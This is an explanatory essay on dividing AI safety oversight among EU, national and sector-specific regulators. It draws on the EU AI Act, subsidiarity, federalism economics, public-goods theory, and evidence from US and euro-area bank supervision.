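# Dividing AI safety oversight between supranational, national and sectoral regulators

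## What AI safety oversight consists of, and who could do it

AI safety oversight is the work public authorities do to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They write rules for the companies that build and use AI, check whether those companies comply, and step in when they do not. Most of the current argument concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable models, but people and organisations almost everywhere use them, so it is not obvious who should be in charge. An international body, the European Union, a national government, a state such as California and the regulator of a single industry can each make a case for overseeing them, and several of these already act at the same time.

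### From model to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a general-purpose model is built and turned into a product. Developers collect and clean data, train a base model on it for weeks or months, and then refine the model with further training. The developers or another company then combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, to make an AI system that people can use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. Different companies often handle different stages. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most companies that want an AI product adapt someone else's model.

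Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer", terms that are also useful outside the EU. A provider is whoever develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

Suppose one company trains a model and three products run on it. A medical software firm builds a triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, and sells it to hospitals. The firm is the provider of that system and each hospital is a deployer. A bank builds a customer service assistant on the same model and runs it under its own name, which makes the bank both provider and deployer. The company that trained the model also offers a public chatbot, so it is the provider of both the model and the chatbot system. People who chat with it in their private lives are not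 deployers, because the Act's definition excludes personal use.

Now suppose the model handles descriptions of pain and distress badly in languages with little text online, a kind of weakness the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the limits of current systems. The triage tool ranks some patients too low, the bank's assistant fails to recognise an urgent complaint from a customer in trouble, and the chatbot gives poor health advice. Each looks like a local problem to the people who run into it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and nobody can see all of them from any single application.

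No single organisation in the AI supply chain knows everything about a system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe what each one knows in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. The company that trains a model knows its limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they bring it into the settings where harm happens. The hospital or bank that uses it understands its own use best but may not know about flaws that someone further up the chain has found. Commercial secrecy is one reason for these gaps. Another is that some faults appear only when components from several companies are combined.

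*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map the links among about 9,700 organisations. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that involve AI models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of the ties, which is as concentrated as a market of roughly 28 equal firms. The links can also run through intermediaries; for example, one entry lists ByteDance as reaching OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. The search started from 36 large model providers, which makes the centre of the network look denser than the edges, and the figures count reported ties, not customers or sales.

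Concern about shared faults predates ChatGPT. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) used the word "homogenization" for the problem and called for research on whether systems adapted from a common base would all fail in the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned of "unprecedented systemic failures" if a whole field came to build on one or a few models. Buying from a different supplier may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These findings concern wrong answers on tests and may not extend to safety failures.

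A fault in the model does not always become a harm. A product maker can filter outputs, keep a nurse in the loop or train the weakness away, and the 2021 paper says that homogenization "is not inevitable". But every product maker then has to find and fix the same fault separately, and for some risks the fix plainly belongs in the model instead. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which one change to the model achieves more reliably than overlapping safeguards in each product. Faults can also arise when a sound model is combined with other components. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current tests examine either models or finished applications and miss the components and interactions between them. An authority that looked only at models would not see those faults.

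### Level of government and type of regulator

People who call for "centralised" AI oversight may mean that a higher level of government should act, for instance the EU instead of France, or that one general AI authority should act instead of the separate regulators of medicine, banking and so on. These choices are independent, and all the combinations exist. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is supranational and general. The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, is supranational and sectoral. National financial supervisors are also sectoral, as are US insurance regulators, which operate at state level.

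The choice between supranational and national oversight depends mostly on spillovers, meaning costs that one jurisdiction's rules create for people outside it, and on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level should act only where lower ones cannot do the job well enough. The choice between a general authority and a sector regulator depends on the expertise needed to spot the danger. A medicines regulator has long practice in weighing clinical evidence and so is suited to judging a triage error, but finding the weakness in the model that caused it is a job for people who test models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) draws the line according to whether general-purpose AI differs from older, single-task AI only in degree, in which case existing regulation still applies, or in kind, in which case governments need new instruments.

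Whether to centralise expertise and which level of government should oversee AI are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, recommends an independent body with concentrated technical expertise and legal authority over police use of general-purpose AI. This would centralise expertise within one sector without requiring a higher level of government.

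### The tasks that make up oversight

AI safety oversight consists of at least six jobs: writing rules, testing models and systems, receiving incident reports, inspecting companies, ordering changes and imposing fines. Different bodies at different levels can do each of them, and often do.

In the EU, the Parliament and the Council write the rules, while enforcement is split. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research note, describes a hybrid in which the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Testing is also split. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Once systems are on the market, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and fine companies.

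Testing a model takes access that only its provider can give. An EU implementing regulation lets the Commission demand the means to inspect and modify a system's state while interacting with the model, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but according to Schwab and colleagues, it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. It can publish its findings but cannot make a company change anything.

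An incident report is only useful if the law sets out who receives it, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if no one files it, according to Schwab and colleagues. The EU's data protection law covers all four, including a 72-hour deadline and fines. About half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have no duty to report serious AI incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, the trigger is a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment.

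Inspections and orders usually require local involvement. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, the AI Office supervises some AI systems directly, but national authorities must help it with inspections on their territory. The Office must also notify the national authority before it withdraws a system from that country's market. Article 75c, which the same amendments added, requires the Office to send a company preliminary findings explaining the measures it is considering before it adopts a non-compliance decision. The article also covers fines.

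Dividing the tasks works badly when the body that finds a problem cannot act on it. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's could act on its results. Their survey leaves out the United States, China and all national security law, so it describes only civilian oversight in places that host no company training the most capable models.

### Who might oversee the hospital, the bank and the chatbot

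Different regulators would oversee the three products. The table lists the main candidates in three places, but which one has jurisdiction often depends on details of the product.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | AI Office | AI Security Institute, by agreement with the company | State authorities, under laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 |
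| Hospital triage tool | National medical device authority, or the general market surveillance authority | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Food and Drug Administration, if the tool counts as a medical device |
| Bank's customer service assistant | National financial supervisor or the general market surveillance authority | Financial Conduct Authority | Federal and state banking regulators |
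| Public chatbot | AI Office | Ofcom, for online content | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |

Wherever personal data is involved, European and British data protection authorities have a say over all three products.

In the EU column, the regulator depends on whether the triage tool is a medical device and, if it isn't, on who built it. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that emergency triage systems may qualify as medical devices if they meet the definition in device law. If the tool qualifies, the device authority would normally oversee it. If it doesn't, a general market surveillance authority does, unless the company that trained the model also built the tool, in which case Article 75 gives oversight to the AI Office. The Act's high-risk requirements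 also start on different dates, 2 December 2027 for emergency triage and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to the compliance company Validaitor, though device law already applies to tools that are devices.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI in regulated financial institutions. A bank's assistant that explains fees is probably not high-risk, and the main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If the same assistant assesses customers' creditworthiness, it becomes high-risk and the financial supervisor oversees it.

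### Coordination failure, expertise gap, overlap and gap

A coordination failure happens when authorities together have the information and powers to deal with a risk but do not combine them in time. Cases may stall between agencies, a finding may never reach the regulator who needs it, or two authorities may make incompatible decisions about the same product. This could happen with the triage tool, because the device authority can examine the tool and the AI Office can examine the model. Under the AI Act, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model may ask the AI Office for help. The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. If the national authority suspects the chatbot's provider of an infringement, it can ask the Office to take the case, and the Office has up to four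 months to say whether it will. People may be relying on the chatbot for health advice during that time.

An authority has an expertise gap when it has legal power over a risk but lacks the staff, knowledge or access to judge it. This gap is the Commission's stated reason for overseeing models itself. Recital 162 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, refers to making best use of centralised expertise. But *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* points out that if one body has all the experts, nobody else can check its evaluations.

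Regulatory overlap means that two or more authorities have power over the same conduct. If a bank's AI assistant reveals one customer's account details to another, the financial supervisor and the data protection authority may both open a case. This can lead to duplicate paperwork or contradictory orders, but one authority may also catch what the other missed. Overlap is therefore a failure only where it does more harm than good.

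Its opposite is the regulatory gap, a risk that no authority has both the power and the means to act on. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and that duties fall mostly on those who use or sell AI products. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they covered legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. In such a country, a medical regulator could take the faulty triage tool off the market, but there might be no authority with a clear power to make the provider repair the model. The bank's assistant and the chatbot would then keep running with the same fault.

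## How scholars decide which level of government should act

One way to close a regulatory gap is to give the missing power to a higher authority, such as an EU or international body. But that reasoning could justify centralising almost any task, so lawyers, philosophers and economists have tried to distinguish good reasons for centralising from weak ones. They mostly studied older subjects such as taxes, pollution and infectious disease, and few had AI in mind. But a faulty model used in thirty countries raises some of the same problems as a polluted river that runs through several.

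### The EU's subsidiarity test

The best-known test is Article 5(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020). In most fields, it allows the EU to act only if member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the objectives themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and the EU can achieve them better because of the "scale or effects" of the action. In *The principle of subsidiarity*, the European Parliament calls these conditions necessity and added value. They apply wherever the EU shares power with its members, including in the internal market, the field in which it passed the AI Act.

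An EU measure has to be necessary and add value. National inspectors can visit a hospital and check how nurses use an AI triage tool. If they do this well enough, EU action isn't necessary, even if EU inspectors might be more consistent. If anyone can download a dangerous model from a server outside Europe, no member state can keep it out, so necessity is easy to show. But EU action adds no value if the EU is no better at keeping the model out. Even when a measure meets both conditions, Article 5(4) also requires proportionality, which means the EU may do no more than its objectives require. It might, for example, set a rule and leave enforcement to national authorities.

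In practice, the subsidiarity test rarely stops an EU law. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft, and if the objections amount to a third of the available votes, the institution that wrote the draft must review it. According to the European Parliament, this has happened three times. The Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to take collective action, while denying that it had breached the principle, and it kept the other two. The Court of Justice can annul a law for breaching subsidiarity, but a 2021 Parliament working paper found that it had never done so. The judges leave lawmakers wide discretion and mainly check whether a detailed statement shows that they had grounds for thinking the EU could do better. No national parliament brought a legal challenge until August 2024, when the French National Assembly contested an EU law on asylum and migration.

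The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal (1998), in *Survey Article: Subsidiarity*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to centralise a task to show that a central unit would perform it more efficiently or effectively. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether an AI could legitimately govern people, draws two reasons for this presumption against centralising from Føllesdal's work. The first is effectiveness, meaning that the lowest level that can do a job well should do it. The second is self-government, which has value in its own right because it lets communities decide matters that mainly affect them.

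These reasons can conflict. Suppose one country would accept a few more errors from diagnostic AI in exchange for shorter waiting lists, and its neighbour would not. A panel of EU experts might choose a sensible level of risk for both. If only effectiveness counted, the panel should decide, provided it chose better than the countries would. If self-government counts too, the citizens of both countries lose some of it even when the panel chooses well, and the gain in effectiveness has to be large enough to make up for that loss. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016) trace the principle's appeal to the idea that self-government usually means more on a smaller scale. The idea has less force for a technical task, such as measuring whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, because a community has little to decide there.

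Whoever sets the objective can largely decide the result of the subsidiarity test. By definition, no member state on its own can achieve the same level of AI safety across the EU, but many can keep patients safe. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) cites Gareth Davies's complaint that, in the EU's version of the principle, the EU's goals are taken for granted and the only question is who should carry them out. Føllesdal's *Subsidiarity* (2025) similarly argues that the principle helps only once the ultimate objectives are settled. It therefore cannot be used to choose between a medicines regulator whose goal is patient safety and a data protection authority whose goal is privacy.

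The test also works poorly when governments could act but won't. Its first condition is about what member states can achieve, and Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli point out that much depends on what a central authority may do when a member is able but unwilling. They sketch five traditions behind subsidiarity, some of which give the member a veto while others let the majority overrule it. A related disagreement is whether the principle only restrains the centre. An article on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, distinguishes negative subsidiarity, which forbids unnecessary action from above, from positive subsidiarity, which requires the higher level to step in when lower ones cannot cope. Article 5(3) is mostly of the negative kind, since it sets out when the EU may act, not when it must.

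Allowing a higher level of government to act only when lower levels cannot address a problem does not reliably keep power local. Canada's Supreme Court has developed a similar test, which allows federal action on matters of national concern that the provinces are unable to address, such as pollution in waterways that cross provincial borders. According to Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, this test has served to justify more federal authority.

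### Spillovers against local differences

Economists have tried to weigh the same considerations with numbers. Wallace Oates set out the central result, the decentralisation theorem, in 1972. If one area's policy has no effect on other areas, and a central government would save no money, letting each area choose its own policy is at least as good as imposing the same policy on all of them. If the policy does affect other areas, the better choice depends on whether ignoring those effects would do more harm than uniformity.

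A small example shows how the weighing works. Countries A and B each decide how strict to make their AI rules. A prefers a strictness of 4 and B prefers 8. Each loses the square of the distance between its actual rule and its preferred one, so a rule of 5 costs A 1 point and a rule of 6 costs it 4. Each unit of one country's strictness also gives the other a benefit of e, because AI products cross the border and safer ones do less damage there. If A's rule is a and B's rule is b, their combined welfare is:

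W = e(a + b) − (a − 4)² − (b − 8)²

If the countries act separately, each ignores the benefit to its neighbour and picks its own favourite, 4 or 8, which gives a combined welfare of 12e. Raising a rule slightly above the favourite barely reduces the country's own welfare, while the neighbour gains e per unit. Combined welfare therefore rises until one more unit would harm the country as much as it helps the neighbour. This happens e/2 above each favourite, at 4 + e/2 and 8 + e/2. Separate rules leave each country e/2 short of this joint optimum, so the total loss is 2 × (e/2)², or e²/2.

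A central authority that must impose one rule on both countries would choose the midpoint, 6 + e/2. This rule takes full account of the spillover, but it is 2 units too strict for A and 2 units too lax for B, so the loss is always 2² + 2² = 8. The central rule does better when e²/2 is greater than 8, which means when e exceeds 4, the gap between what the two countries want. The table shows one case on each side of this threshold, along with two other kinds of central rule.

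| | Weak spillover (e = 2) | Strong spillover (e = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 4 and 8, loss of 2 | 4 and 8, loss of 18 |
| One uniform rule | 7 and 7, loss of 8 | 9 and 9, loss of 8 |
| Best central minimum, stricter rules allowed | 5 and 8, loss of 1 | 9 and 9, loss of 8 |
| Central rule that varies by country | 5 and 9, no loss | 7 and 11, no loss |

Combined welfare doesn't show who gains and who loses. With e = 6, moving from separate rules to the uniform 9 raises combined welfare from 72 to 82, but A's welfare falls from 48 to 29 while B's rises from 24 to 53. A would vote against the change unless B paid it at least 19 in compensation, which B could do and still be better off. Something similar happened with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006),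 the economist Scott Barrett describes how a 1990 amendment compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying, while countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

The bottom row of the table shows the main objection to the theorem, which assumes that a central authority sets uniform rules. If the authority can set different rules for different countries, it can account for both the spillover and local preferences, and in this example both countries end up better off than when each sets its own rules. Central rules do not always have to be uniform. EU law can leave choices to member states, and a central regulator can apply one standard differently in different settings.

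The case for separate rules then has to rest on what central authorities know and how they behave. The authority in the example knows that A wants 4 and B wants 8, but a real one has to find this out from governments and companies that have reasons to exaggerate. It also has to get its rules through a legislature. If a bare majority decides, the winning countries can write rules that suit themselves and leave the rest with the costs. If every country gets a share, voters have a reason to elect representatives with more extreme tastes than their own, since other countries will pay part of the bill. Either way, the varied rules that result may be far from 7 and 11.

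A central minimum that countries may exceed requires less information, and in this example the best minimum is never worse than either separate rules or the best uniform rule. A weak central rule that also forbids stricter local ones can be much worse. Suppose lobbying pushes the uniform rule down to 4 for both countries. Combined welfare is then 8e − 16, against 12e for separate rules, a loss of 16 + 4e that grows with the spillover. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) makes the general point that stronger spillovers can favour decentralisation where separate governments would provide more than the centre does. A large spillover is therefore a reason to centralise, including through preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law in the United States), only if the central rule is at least as strong as the rules it replaces.

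The cost of oversight can also favour a central rule. Suppose every authority needs its own team of AI testers, and a team costs 7 on the same scale as the other numbers. Separate rules need two teams and a central rule needs one. With e = 2, the extra team raises the loss from separate rules from 2 to 9, so the uniform rule, with a loss of 8, is better even though the spillover is weak. Shani and Reingewertz combine spillovers, differences in preference and economies of scale in a model with national, regional and local governments. They find that a middle tier can solve problems between neighbours without passing them to the top. For AI, the EU is such a middle tier, between national governments and any future world body.

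The example assumes that everyone knows the costs and benefits of each unit of strictness. For AI nobody does, and the example leaves out what governments could learn from one another. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) includes in its survey "laboratory federalism", the idea that governments can try different policies and copy what works. If two countries have different testing rules, for instance, their neighbours can compare the results. But this argument for varying rules is stronger for bank chatbots than for a danger that could do its damage before anyone had learned from it.

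### Protections that depend on the best effort or the weakest

In the example with A and B, strictness adds up, and a unit from one country is worth as much as a unit from the other, but many protections combine differently. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examined how contributions combine in a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 6 and 2. Each gets 17 if the good is a sum, 9 (the largest effort) if it is a best-shot good, and 2 (the smallest) if it is a weakest-link good.

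Barrett gives the polio vaccines as an example of a best-shot good. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed them in the United States with money from an American charity, and now the whole world uses them. A good safety test of a general-purpose model is similar. Products built on the model inherit its weaknesses, so one thorough test can serve everyone, while twenty superficial ones may all miss a dangerous fault. This holds only if the tester shares its results and others trust them. The test also covers only the model, so a hospital would still have to find out how its own staff use a triage tool built on it.

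Barrett argues that whether anyone pays for a best-shot good depends on how the benefits are spread. A country that would gain more than the whole cost will probably pay even if nobody else does, and he gives the United States and polio as an example. Otherwise countries have to share the cost. If a test costs 10, and three countries would gain 6, 5 and 4 from it, no country will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 15. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, exists under a 1953 treaty for this sort of reason. A shared testing body would need its members' money and some agreement about what to test, but it would not need power over them.

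Containment is a weakest-link good. A disease is not eradicated until every country is rid of it, and if one country lets bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, travellers will carry the resistant strains to others. If people anywhere can use or copy a dangerous model over the internet, rules on securing and releasing it protect the world only as well as the laxest jurisdiction that hosts such a model. Only a few countries may matter, however, because one where nobody can train or run such a model does not yet weaken containment, even if its laws are lax.

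The theory and the cases differ on which kind of good is harder to supply. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with goods whose supply is the sum of all contributions, shirking is less of a problem for weakest-link goods and more of a problem for best-shot goods. With a weakest-link good, the smallest effort sets the level of protection for everyone, so a country that does less than the others reduces its own protection by the same amount and gains little by leaving the work to them. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts, so a country can relax once another is doing the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), and their results strongly supported it.

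Barrett's international cases are less encouraging about weak links. He reports that governments do very little about drug resistance, although the means to stop it exist. On bioterrorism, he expects countries to underspend on prevention, because each gets only a fraction of the global benefit and none can rely on the rest to stop an attack. The difference is probably because the theory is about people who could all do their part, while some countries cannot. Smallpox eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet it came close to failing, and some poor countries could not have managed it without help. Barrett also thinks a treaty may be the wrong tool for weakest-link goods, since countries are free not to join and one country's absence can undermine the result. For AI containment, money and technical help for the weakest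 regulators could therefore matter as much as an international body with formal powers.

Some cross-border problems need no enforcement. Countries that share a land border almost always drive on the same side of the road, and Sweden switched sides in 1967 to cut accidents, without a treaty requiring it. Pilots and air traffic controllers need more detailed rules, which a UN agency writes, but every airline already wants to be understood. A common format for AI incident reports would probably need no enforcement either. Getting governments to send in the reports is harder, because a report can embarrass a country or hurt one of its companies. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out, China kept it secret. It had no legal duty to report the outbreak, because the international health rules of the time required reports only on plague, cholera and yellow fever.

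### Several authorities at once

These tests help to choose one level for a task, but in practice several authorities often share it, and some scholars think they should. Rost summarises two ways of dividing authority among levels, described by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks. In Type I governance, a few levels each have general responsibilities, as in a federal country with a national government, states and towns. In Type II, each body has a single task, the bodies' territories overlap, and governments can create or change them as needed. The UN's civil aviation agency is close to this type.

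AI oversight mixes the two types. The EU, its member states and their regions form a Type I structure, while a medicines regulator or an AI testing institute is a specialised Type II body. Much of the difficulty in deciding who should supervise the triage tool arises where the two types meet. A Type I system has a court or a parliament that can settle most disputes between levels, but specialised bodies often have no common superior. Rost adopts Hooghe and Marks's condition that the boundaries around such bodies must be explicit enough for a court to enforce.

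Polycentric governance, an idea associated with the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, is a system with many decision-making centres that act independently but take account of one another. Its supporters value the variety of institutions, the room to experiment and the backup that several centres provide. Rost notes that a single higher authority would reduce all three. The idea is easier to defend for harms that stay local than for weakest-link dangers, where having more centres creates more places for something to go wrong.

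The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for deliberate overlap in 1969, when reformers tended to treat duplication in government as waste. He took his argument from engineering, where a back-up can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. If two regulators each miss one dangerous fault in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in twenty-five will get past both. Making a single regulator that good would probably cost much more than adding a second mediocre one.

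A second regulator helps less when both make the same mistakes. Suppose each regulator misses one fault in five, and half of those misses happen because both rely on the same misleading test report from the model's provider. Together they then miss one fault in nine, and adding more regulators who rely on the same report could not bring that below one in ten. A second authority therefore adds most when it has its own evidence, for example when a medical regulator looks at patient outcomes while a model tester looks at the model. Two regulators also make more false alarms. If each wrongly blocks one safe product in ten, their errors are unrelated and either can block a product alone, 19 in 100 safe products will be kept off the market.

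Overlap can also make regulators less careful. When two agencies watch the same product, finding a fault is a best-shot good, because one discovery protects everybody. Each agency may then leave the search to the other, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts. Requiring each agency to do a set part of the search and report on it would reduce this temptation.

American legal scholars have studied overlapping authority as a choice lawmakers make. Jacob Gersen argues that Congress can deliberately give two agencies power over the same field so that they compete, build expertise and check each other. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in a 2012 article on shared regulatory space, accept that shared authority is common in American government and often useful, and focus on making it work. Agencies can consult one another before acting, sign agreements about who does what, or write rules jointly, as the US environment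 and road safety agencies did for car emissions and fuel economy. Merging the agencies is more drastic and can lose the benefits of having two. Neither argument shows that overlap works well in a given case. That has to be measured, in fields such as banking and privacy.

### Five questions about a task

These theories suggest five questions to ask about any task in AI oversight. The questions apply to tasks rather than whole industries because the answers for testing a model can differ from those for inspecting the hospital that uses it. The answers for a single task can also favor different levels of government, and none of the theories gives a formula for combining them.

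1. Does the harm cross borders? A badly trained nurse who misreads a triage tool harms patients in one hospital. A fault in the underlying model can harm patients wherever hospitals use it. What counts is the size of the spillover compared with the differences between countries, and whether a lax neighbour can undo everyone else's protection.

2. Does one evaluation serve all? If it does, repeating it in every country wastes scarce testers, and governments should pool their money or rely on whoever tests best. If the result depends on the local language, the patients or the way staff use the tool, someone has to test again on the spot.

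3. Do local needs differ? Countries may disagree about how much risk to accept, and that is a reason to leave them a choice. A country that is lax only because its neighbours bear the damage has a much weaker claim to one. Where both motives are present, a common minimum with room for stricter rules may be better than either a uniform rule or none.

4. Who has the knowledge? Specialists in testing models are few, which favours bringing them together. Knowledge of how a bank treats its customers or how a ward runs at night is spread out, and central officials would have trouble collecting it. A task that needs both kinds will need at least two authorities, with a legal duty to pass information between them.

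5. What happens if the responsible authority fails? It may lack staff, misjudge the evidence or give in to pressure from a company or a government. If the likely damage is small and reversible, a single authority can learn from its mistakes. If the damage could be severe and permanent, a second authority is worth the extra cost, provided that it has its own evidence and the power to act on it.

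## What banking, privacy and US agencies show about shared supervision

Oversight of general-purpose AI is too new for anyone to have measured which way of dividing it works best. Central and local authorities have shared supervision in other fields for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. The best data come from banking, where examiners grade thousands of banks on a common scale. Some of those banks later fail, so researchers can check whether the grades were too favorable.

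### The same American banks under two examiners

An American bank can get its charter, or licence, from the federal government or a state. The state's banking department and a federal agency both supervise a state-chartered bank. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. Examiners from either supervisor read the bank's loan files, meet its managers and rate it from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches.

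Banks choose their charter, and a bank with risky plans may pick the regulator it expects to be easier, so a simple gap between state and federal ratings could reflect differences between the banks rather than the examiners. The Riegle Act of 1994 made a fairer comparison possible. To spare banks two examinations a year, it led state and federal examiners to take turns, usually every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the turns depend on the calendar and not on a bank's health, both examiners should find banks in the same condition on average over many banks and rounds. A steady difference in the ratings must then come from the examiners.

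The difference was large. The table shows how many of the rating changes came from the federal side, which would be about half if examiners on both sides were equally strict.

| Banks whose examiners alternate between | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| State and Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| State and FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the rotation | 62% | 45% |

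Federal examiners also made 69% of the downgrades that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the ratings of a bank's management, which depend most on the examiner's judgement. State examiners were more likely to raise ratings after federal examiners had lowered them, so on average a bank's rating rose and fell as the two took turns.

In the quarters after a federal examination, banks also reported more capital, more overdue loans and lower profits, which suggests that federal examiners made them recognise bad loans and set money aside. These effects were modest, at 3% to 5% of a bank's usual variation for each extra quarter under federal supervision. Agarwal and colleagues found no change in lending growth. Some banks began to adjust about six months before a federal visit, so the gap in ratings probably understates the difference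 between the examiners.

The banks' later record suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. States where the gap was wider had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the bailout money they had received in the financial crisis. An individual bank was also 40% more likely to end up with a 4 or a 5 when the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that leniency caused the trouble. They add that the best number of troubled banks is not zero, since banks have to take some risks.

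The start of the rotation gives better evidence about cause. Banks that had faced a federal examiner every year now faced one every other year. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with similar federally chartered banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed. After the switch, the rotating banks got better ratings, held slightly less capital, reported fewer bad loans and spent less on overheads. The reform cut red tape but also made supervision more lenient.

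The local economy was the strongest predictor of how much softer state examiners were than federal ones. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider, probably because state officials feared for local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings closer to the federal ones, while the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation. In states where many examiners moved on to jobs in finance, the examiners were stricter, perhaps because finance companies hire the better ones.

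The finding about concern for local jobs is the one most likely to apply to AI. A state or small country that hosts a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) has jobs and tax revenue to protect, and because there are so few of these companies, one can matter more to its home than any single small bank. The finding on training suggests that adding staff to a weak AI regulator may not be enough. The numbers don't apply to AI because they come from fairly small banks that had started with a good rating, and the two examiners were applying identical rules.

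The method would be very hard to copy in AI oversight. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the FDIC was examining 4,193 state-chartered banks and the Federal Reserve 826, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Regulators also have no shared scale for rating these developers and few past failures to check a rating against, so an AI regulator could be too lenient for years before anyone could show it.

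Giving the whole job to one agency would not make supervision uniform either. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that predicts a bank's supervisory rating from its observable condition, and it explains 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. Part of the remaining variation comes from individual examiners, some of whom are persistently stricter than others. Banks take more risk after unexpectedly lenient ratings.

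US policy has meanwhile shifted towards giving states a larger role in bank supervision. The Federal Reserve told its staff in a memo to rely more on state examinations, according to National Mortgage News' *State regulators optimistic about shift in bank supervision*. State regulators welcomed the change, but some observers feared it would increase risk in the banking system.

### Moving the largest euro area banks to the ECB

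Until 2014, national authorities supervised the euro area's banks. During the financial crisis they had handled failing cross-border banks without much coordination, and governments responded by creating the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). Under it the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the banks that count as significant, and national authorities supervise the others. As Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* explains, a bank is significant if it meets any one of these criteria:

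- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
- It has subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and its cross-border assets or liabilities exceed 20% of the total.
- It has asked for or received money from the euro area's rescue funds.

Since January 2026 the ECB has directly supervised 112 banks and national authorities have supervised 2,139, according to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025). The ECB's group includes banks that matter to one small country as well as the very large ones. It supervises the European holding company of the payments firm Revolut, for example, because the company's assets exceed €5 billion and a fifth of Lithuania's GDP. The ECB can also take over supervision of a smaller bank that threatens financial stability.

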